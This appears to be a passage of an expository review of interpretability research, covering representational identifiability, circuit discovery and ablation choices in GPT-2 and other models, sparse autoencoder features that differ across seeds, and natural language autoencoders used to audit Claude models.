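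### Nearly identical probabilities

Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations are far from linearly related.

KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model, given a picture of a truck, assigns a probability of 0.9999 to "truck", 0.00009 to "car" and 0.00001 to "ship", and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002. But the theorem of Roeder and colleagues depends on the ratios between probabilities, and the ratio of "car" to "ship" is 9 in the first model and 1/9 in the second. These small probabilities reflect how each model arranges trucks, cars and ships in its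 representation.

For their proof, Nielsen and colleagues took a model with a cluster of representations for each label and rearranged the clusters to make a second model. They then made both models more confident by lengthening the output vectors. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity between their representations stayed at about 0.001 or less, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

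They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear similarity between their representations was only 0.55. This is a weaker demonstration than the proof, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small. The representations also had just two dimensions, which made the arrangement easy to see but left little room to separate the ten labels.

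Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary. If this distance is small enough, the models' representations must be similar. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to be informative, but in experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Extending the guarantee to earlier layers would first require an identifiability theorem for those layers, and proving one remains an open problem.

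### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Researchers sometimes want to know whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. If a small model works the same way as a large one, studying the small one may be enough to understand both. Sun and Toneva developed a test for this called *congruity*, which applies their criterion of equivalent implementations.

The researcher first identifies the components that don't matter for the task and alters them to produce variants of each network, which should still use the original algorithm. The test then compares the first network's activations with those of one of its own variants and with those of the second network, and records which one a linear map can match more closely. If the two networks share an algorithm, the first network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, giving a score near 1. If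 its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. With 20 comparisons, the score would be 1 if the network's own variants were closer in 10, and 0.1 if they were closer in 19.

To check the test on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they made 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so they also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

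They then tried it on language models that had to end a sentence with the right name, the task from the experiments on dormant pathways. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and a basic design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

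Congruity only partly avoids underdetermination. The researcher needs to know which components matter before making the variants, and, as with the XOR networks, several circuits can pass the same test. The result also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that if the interpretation describes only the network's overall behaviour, every network with that behaviour implements it, but if it includes every detail of the computation, only an exact copy does. Comparing a Clock with a Pizza would require a level of detail between these extremes, and the answer could depend on which level the researcher chose.

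## Neuron groups and circuits in language models

In pretrained language models, researchers can't list every circuit as they did for the XOR network. They usually present a single circuit or group of neurons and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour. In 2026, for example, the interpretability company Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

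The random control shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons would work as well. Yavuz, who describes the demonstration in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Because Yavuz selected the neurons, the results don't confirm or refute Goodfire's.

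### Twelve neurons for capital cities

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz measured the *margin*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and selected 12 neurons that strongly affected it. Setting these neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help the model recall capitals.

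But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations hardly vary between questions, so there is no sign that the neurons store which city is correct. Zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that later layers rely on. Deleting a neuron with a constant value can cause the same problem in XOR circuits.

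### Separate subsets that flip the answer

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), then copied them into its run on the full question. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

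| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions that two separate subsets could each flip | Fewest neurons that flipped the Lion King question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. Subsets with no neuron in common existed more often when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen.

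Adding up the neurons' individual effects could produce this pattern. For example, if six neurons each lower the margin by 1.1 and the margin is 3, any three of them can flip the answer, so the six can be split into two separate groups that each flip it. If the margin is 4, a flip takes four neurons, and any two groups of four must overlap. The real neurons' effects were close to additive, so the separate subsets may be parts of one sum rather than distinct mechanisms.

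The subsets' effect is also only partly specific to Simba. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, while copying them from the matching first step removed 152% to 189%. Part of the flip therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the wrong one.

### Components that take over

Some redundancy in language models is real. The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

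McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it across ordinary training text, though it is noisy and usually incomplete. Compensation can also come from parts that aren't spare copies of the missing one. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), some heads normally lower the score of a name that other heads are copying. When the copying heads are removed, these heads lower it less, which helps restore the lead.

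Self-repair makes it risky to judge a component by removing only that component. Suppose one head supplies a lead of 3, a backup head supplies the same lead if the first is missing, and a third head does nothing. Removing either the backup or the third head from the intact model has no effect, so this test can't distinguish them. Once the first head has been removed, removing the backup lowers the lead to 0, while removing the third head still has no effect.

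Gong and colleagues rank components by how much their effect grows after the main heads are removed, which can settle which heads are backups when interventions on the intact model leave this open. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for these particular heads.

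### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a model can have very different circuits for the same task, not just one circuit with backups. They treated GPT-2 as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep. After finding one circuit for the name task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero.

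Across 20 searches, the circuits had an average of 929 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. They attribute this to the large number of possible circuits. If a model's output is roughly a sum of contributions, many different subsets of those contributions can give nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both equal 5.

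The 4% figure understates how much the circuits have in common. Using only the 11 connections found in every circuit, the model got over 90% of the answers right. Using only three of these, which form a single path through one late attention head, it got 86.7%. The removal tests are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model's accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the search has also switched off connections that interfere with it.

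The three-connection path also shows how a circuit can produce the right answer by a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. *Copy Suppression* examined the path's attention head, which lowers the scores of words from earlier in the text. The path leaves out the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head presumably attends to every word equally. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so John's score should fall further, leaving Mary with the higher score. In the full model, the head counteracts the heads that copy Mary's name.

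Chen and colleagues also report that no single connection in the path is essential, since the full model kept at least 99.8% accuracy when any one of them was removed. Circuits that avoided all three connections averaged only 52.3% on the whole task, but did well when the search covered sentences with just one order of names. Those sentences are easier because the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could copy it from there.

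### The choice of ablation

Researchers can disable the rest of the model in many ways when they test a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested an earlier, hand-built circuit for the name task. In the original test, the circuit preserved 87% of the correct name's lead. Other reasonable tests gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The tests differed in whether researchers disabled whole components or single connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they made the replacements at every word.

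The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives a score of 100%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Setting a component to zero deletes everything it carries, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing its activation with an average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only what varies between them, such as which name is correct. A circuit must therefore include the components that signal a name to pass the zeroing test, but not to pass the averaging test, so two circuits that differ for this reason can both be correct.

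Miller and colleagues confirmed this on two tiny transformers whose weights came from a known program. One of them calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so zeroing it breaks the program but swapping in its value from another input has no effect. Three automated methods seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits because the researchers had defined "correct" by zeroing while the methods used swaps. Once the definitions matched, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

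Researchers also choose whether to keep all of a component's outgoing connections in the circuit or only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping them all could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Thousands of reasonable analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many such choices together. The study used GPT-2 Small and the name task, and took every setting from published software:

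- the objective used to find the circuit
- the ablation method
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the model does the task mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

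| Pairs compared | Different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. Mahale regards the two most common statements as contradictory, but they could describe the same ranking of connections cut off at different points. The ten most important connections might be late, while most of the top 10,000 are early. The 27.1% disagreement rate is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing only the locations of circuits of equal size. It is lower than the rate for random circuits, so the methods do find something, but it is high for a statement with only three possible values.

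Structurally different circuits might still do the same thing, so Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. The circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

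That is correct, but it doesn't show that there are thousands of rival mechanisms. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% and rose with size, and a third of them had only ten connections. A circuit that barely beats guessing explains the model's success too poorly to rival a good explanation. The largest circuits got most sentences right and all led to the same statement about the model. Their low kappa shows only that they failed on different sentences.

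### Variation in the model or in the method

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a single search method. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, some with common words and others with rarer ones. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three runs on the same kind of words, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five word conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. The tests could also detect real differences, since they distinguished the circuits for two separate rules in all six small transformers that the researchers had trained to use both.

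The two studies are compatible, because Mahale changed the method and included circuits that barely did the task, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and, except for the smallest model, compared only circuits that did the task well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the effect of the method directly and found that the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits found with two different methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits found with one of those methods for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

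Finding the same circuit every time with one method is weak evidence that it is the only one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits from three runs with different seeds and data. This rules out much of the sampling noise, but the method could have the same bias in every run.

Other variation comes from the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that a better way of scoring connections improved or preserved the stability of circuits across new samples of sentences of the same form. But rewording the sentences also changed the circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, sentence forms fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped within each group but hardly at all between groups. The model seems to handle the two groups differently, so both circuits can be correct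 for their own sentences, and it is misleading to call either one "the agreement circuit".

When two circuits are both supposed to handle the same sentences, removing them is more informative than comparing their connections. If each is a complete alternative, the model should still work after losing the parts unique to one circuit, but fail after losing both sets of unique parts. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small come close to this pattern. The same test would be worth running on the circuits Chen and colleagues found, leaving the 96 shared connections in place.

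### Circuits as evidence for a regulator

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". Circuits may be weaker evidence of this logic than they seem, because Mahale's results suggest that two competent analysts could file incompatible accounts of the same model. A provider could also try many settings and file the most reassuring result without falsifying anything.

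Mahale proposes that providers declare all the settings a competent analyst could defend, and file a statement only if enough of those settings produce it. The loosest standard in the study required 80%, but the most common statement reached only 41.1%. A vaguer statement with only two possible versions reached 72.9%. The study covers one small model and one task, so these figures may not apply to the systems the Act regulates.

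This rule would expose selective reporting, but the methods could agree on a false statement if they share a mistake. The rule also gives equal weight to a ten-connection circuit that barely does the task and one that does it well, and a provider could pass by making the statement vague enough. An auditor could more easily check a narrower claim, such as how much a specified ablation lowers accuracy on specified inputs. That claim can be true even if the model has other circuits for the task, but it doesn't establish the system's general logic.

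## Sparse autoencoders that find different features

A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that breaks the model's activations into pieces called features, many of which are easier to label than neurons. However, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can produce quite different features.

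### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE has a *dictionary* of learned directions, usually many more than there are numbers in the activation. It rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of these directions plus a fixed offset b:

ĥ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + b

Each feature has a direction d of length 1 and a weight z that is zero or positive. An encoder calculates the weights, using a second learned direction for each feature to detect it in the activation. In the older ReLU type of SAE, training minimises

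‖h − ĥ‖² + α·(z1 + z2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The newer TopK type has no penalty. It keeps the k largest weights for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7α with two directions and 5α with one. If the first direction stands for "French" and the second for "question", the SAE will represent a French question with one feature, even if the model handles the two properties separately.

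*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this preference explains some odd results. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE has separate features for the digits and the letters but none for base64 in general. Dorrell proves that, in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. A "digits in base64" feature would be active only when a general base64 feature was, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. The split therefore results from the SAE's objective and isn't evidence that the model lacks a general category for base64.

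### Labels and their scores

To label a feature, researchers usually collect passages that strongly activate it and ask a language model what they have in common. A language model given only the label then predicts which other passages activate the feature. Researchers use the proportion it gets right, called the *detection score*, to decide whether to accept the label.

Labels can depend on which passages the labelling model is given. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports five labels for one feature in Pythia-160M, each based on a different sample of passages. They include "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". The labels were similar in topic, but their scores on a test that compares predicted activations with real ones ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. Their detection scores varied less, from 0.50 to 0.65,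 but these are not much better than guessing if half the passages activate the feature.

Some features respond to several distinct patterns, and *SAGE* (2025) argues that a label written in a single pass often misses this. In its method, a language model proposes several explanations, tests them on the SAE and revises them. Even a high score on automatic labelling tests doesn't show that a feature is a natural unit of the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which random features matched trained SAEs on such tests.

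### A circle has no preferred directions

Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly round a circle, and an SAE describes them with four directions: right, up, left and down. The point at 60 degrees, (0.5, 0.87), is 0.5 of "right" plus 0.87 of "up". If we turn all four directions by 30 degrees, the same point is 0.87 of the direction at 30 degrees plus 0.5 of the direction at 120 degrees. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. The sparsity penalty may change for a particular point, but its average over the circle stays the same, so more data can't give a reason to prefer either set of directions.

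*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes SAEs trained on such a circle. With two features, the SAE adjusted its offset so that both were active at every point. With ten features, their directions spread out around the circle, and there was no natural choice of where to put them.

This matters for real models because some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can use a small group of features that together span the whole curve, or many features that each cover a short stretch. In the second case, each feature's label would describe only part of the concept. The paper therefore recommends looking for groups of related features.

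### How many features two seeds share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match features between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

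By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly reduced the share of features found in only one SAE. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features.

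Larger dictionaries and larger values of k both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective. Unlike the rotations of the circle, which are exactly tied, some of these local optima may be worse than others.

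Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M. They compared only the dictionary directions and left out features that had a match in just one of the other two SAEs. Of the rest, 15% had a match in both after 50 million tokens of training, and 76% did after a billion.

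An SAE can pass its main acceptance test, accurate reconstruction, long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens produced close matches to the larger run for 2% of features, and training on 50 million did so for 29%, although reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run.

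### Stable features and shared subspaces

With only two seeds, we can't tell whether a feature that fails to reappear is rarely found or was missed by chance. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They calculated how often each feature's direction reappeared in the other 95 SAEs, again counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

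Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features, removing four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing the stable features damaged both much more.

Stable and unstable features also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negative phrases. GPT-5 told stable from unstable features 88% of the time from their labels alone. Each detection score came from only 14 passages, so any one label's score is unreliable, but perfect scores were 4.5 times as common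 among stable features.

The unstable features of different SAEs occupied a similar subspace, even though the individual features didn't recur. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same subspace differently, as with the rotated directions on the circle.

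To show how this could happen, they made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs still captured much of the plane itself.

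This mechanism may not explain all the instability in GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The artificial features shared a plane, but the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions, so some overlap between seeds was inevitable.

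Stable features were not just matched to arbitrary neighbours in another SAE, which could happen by chance in a region with many similar directions. Lim and colleagues expected features in crowded regions to be less stable for a related reason, but found that they were more stable. They then compared when matched features were active. The typical correlation between partners was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. For the second-best match, it was at most 0.03.

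Features that respond to the same inputs could still have different effects on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models by removing a feature and, separately, its partner from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the partners. Some matched features therefore have similar effects on the output, but a pairing algorithm gives every feature a partner, including features with no real equivalent.

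### Making features more consistent

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with about 60 active features per token:

| Type of SAE | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
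| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k. The ReLU SAE had hardly any unstable features but gave the worst reconstruction. About 8% of the TopK SAEs' features were still unstable after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling features from many SAEs, removing duplicates and initializing a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. But some of its features became less stable during this training, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

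In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the proportion of live features shared between seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%, by the same strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used. However, about 90% of the features died. In one setting, an ordinary SAE had 16,384 live features and the penalised one had 1,699, so the number of shared features rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit came from finding a better dictionary size, and that a smaller SAE without the penalty might learn similar features.

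They also report that steering with a feature's direction changed the model's text as expected 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But these figures include only features that received a valid label. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE received one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. If we count the unlabelled features as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%.

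### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a classic condition based on the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is more than 2m, no activation has two different exact descriptions that each use at most m features. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, so the spark would have to be 2m or less.

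In the dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), any two directions are linearly independent but the three together are not, so the spark is 3. Descriptions with one feature are therefore unique, but descriptions with two may not be, as in the earlier example of the activation (3, 4).

This condition assumes that the dictionary is known and the reconstruction is exact. When an SAE must also learn the dictionary, the data need to contain varied combinations of features. If two features always appeared together in the same proportions, nothing would show that they were separate. When reconstruction is only approximate, two descriptions can be nearly equivalent even if the directions are technically independent.

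Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, address both difficulties. They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two SAEs can have exactly the same features and reconstruct equally well but disagree about which features are active. They then prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same features and weights, apart from order and sign, if:

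- both reconstruct almost every activation well
- the features active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal
- features occur in varied enough combinations
- their weights also vary enough within each combination

The match becomes exact as the reconstruction error falls to zero. The theorem doesn't imply that the shared features are the ones the model uses, or that training will find a dictionary that meets these conditions.

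To apply the theory, Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three ways. They allowed negative weights, penalised overlap between features likely to be active together, and used a more powerful encoder. On artificial data with random directions, the overlap between the sets of features that two SAEs activated rose from 0.11 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Pythia-160M, however, the full design scored 0.38, slightly below the ordinary TopK SAE's 0.40, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Allowing negative weights without the other two changes gave the highest score, 0.63. Nelson and colleagues suggest that optimisation is the remaining obstacle for the full design.

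Other guarantees also need strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique solution only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds even when the number of features is unknown, but it still assumes a limit on how many can occur together and identifies only the smallest set that accounts for the data.

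### Useful descriptions or the model's own units?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the units a model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest a more optimistic view, in which the stable features and shared subspaces are real and only the way each seed divides those subspaces is arbitrary.

Stability is good evidence that a feature reflects something about the activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though some labels still had high detection scores. But stability doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit. If French questions were common enough, SAEs from every seed might combine "French" and "question" into one feature, because their training favors short descriptions. Comparing seeds can't reveal a bias that they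 all share, just as finding the same circuit repeatedly with one method doesn't rule out other circuits.

Instability also doesn't show that a feature is arbitrary. In the artificial data, the 20 features in the plane were real, but the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by analysing the errors in the SAEs' reconstructions, though they relied on knowing how many there were. On the circle, by contrast, there is no fact about which directions are correct. In a real model, we usually don't know which case applies.

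The evidence is therefore stronger for the shared subspaces than for treating every stable feature as one of the model's own units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and testing important features with interventions. Removing a feature should remove the behaviour it supposedly represents, adding it should produce that behaviour, and neither should have unrelated effects. A feature that passes these tests can be useful for monitoring or control even if an SAE trained with another seed would have divided the activations differently.

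Claims that a model *lacks* a feature are much harder to support. If an SAE has no feature for deception, an SAE trained with another seed might find one, or the model might represent deception through a combination of features whose separate labels don't mention it. This makes it hard to check that a model would never lie by listing all its features, as some researchers hoped to do.

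## Models that describe activations in English

Researchers have to label the features of a sparse autoencoder after training. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses English text instead of a dictionary of features. One language model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into a short description, and another, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used them to audit Claude models before release.

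An NLA is still judged by how accurately it reconstructs activations, and it can pass this test with descriptions that are mostly false. Even so, the descriptions depend on the activation, and some have led researchers to discoveries they could confirm in other ways.

### From activation to text and back

Kongsomjit and colleagues could train their translator for soft prompts on tasks with known descriptions. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so an NLA has to learn mainly from the activations themselves. Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. The reconstructor reads the description, and a learned map converts its own activation at the last token into a guess ĥ at the original activation h. Training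 minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the reconstruction term from the loss of a sparse autoencoder. It doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even readable.

Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

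A fresh copy of the target model has never received its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word, so it describes them with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the answers. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

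The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor produces an activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If the original activation is (0.6, 0.8), a description that yields (0.6, 0.6) has a squared error of 0.04 and one that yields (0, 1) has a squared error of 0.4, so training favours the first. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

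### What auditors have found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

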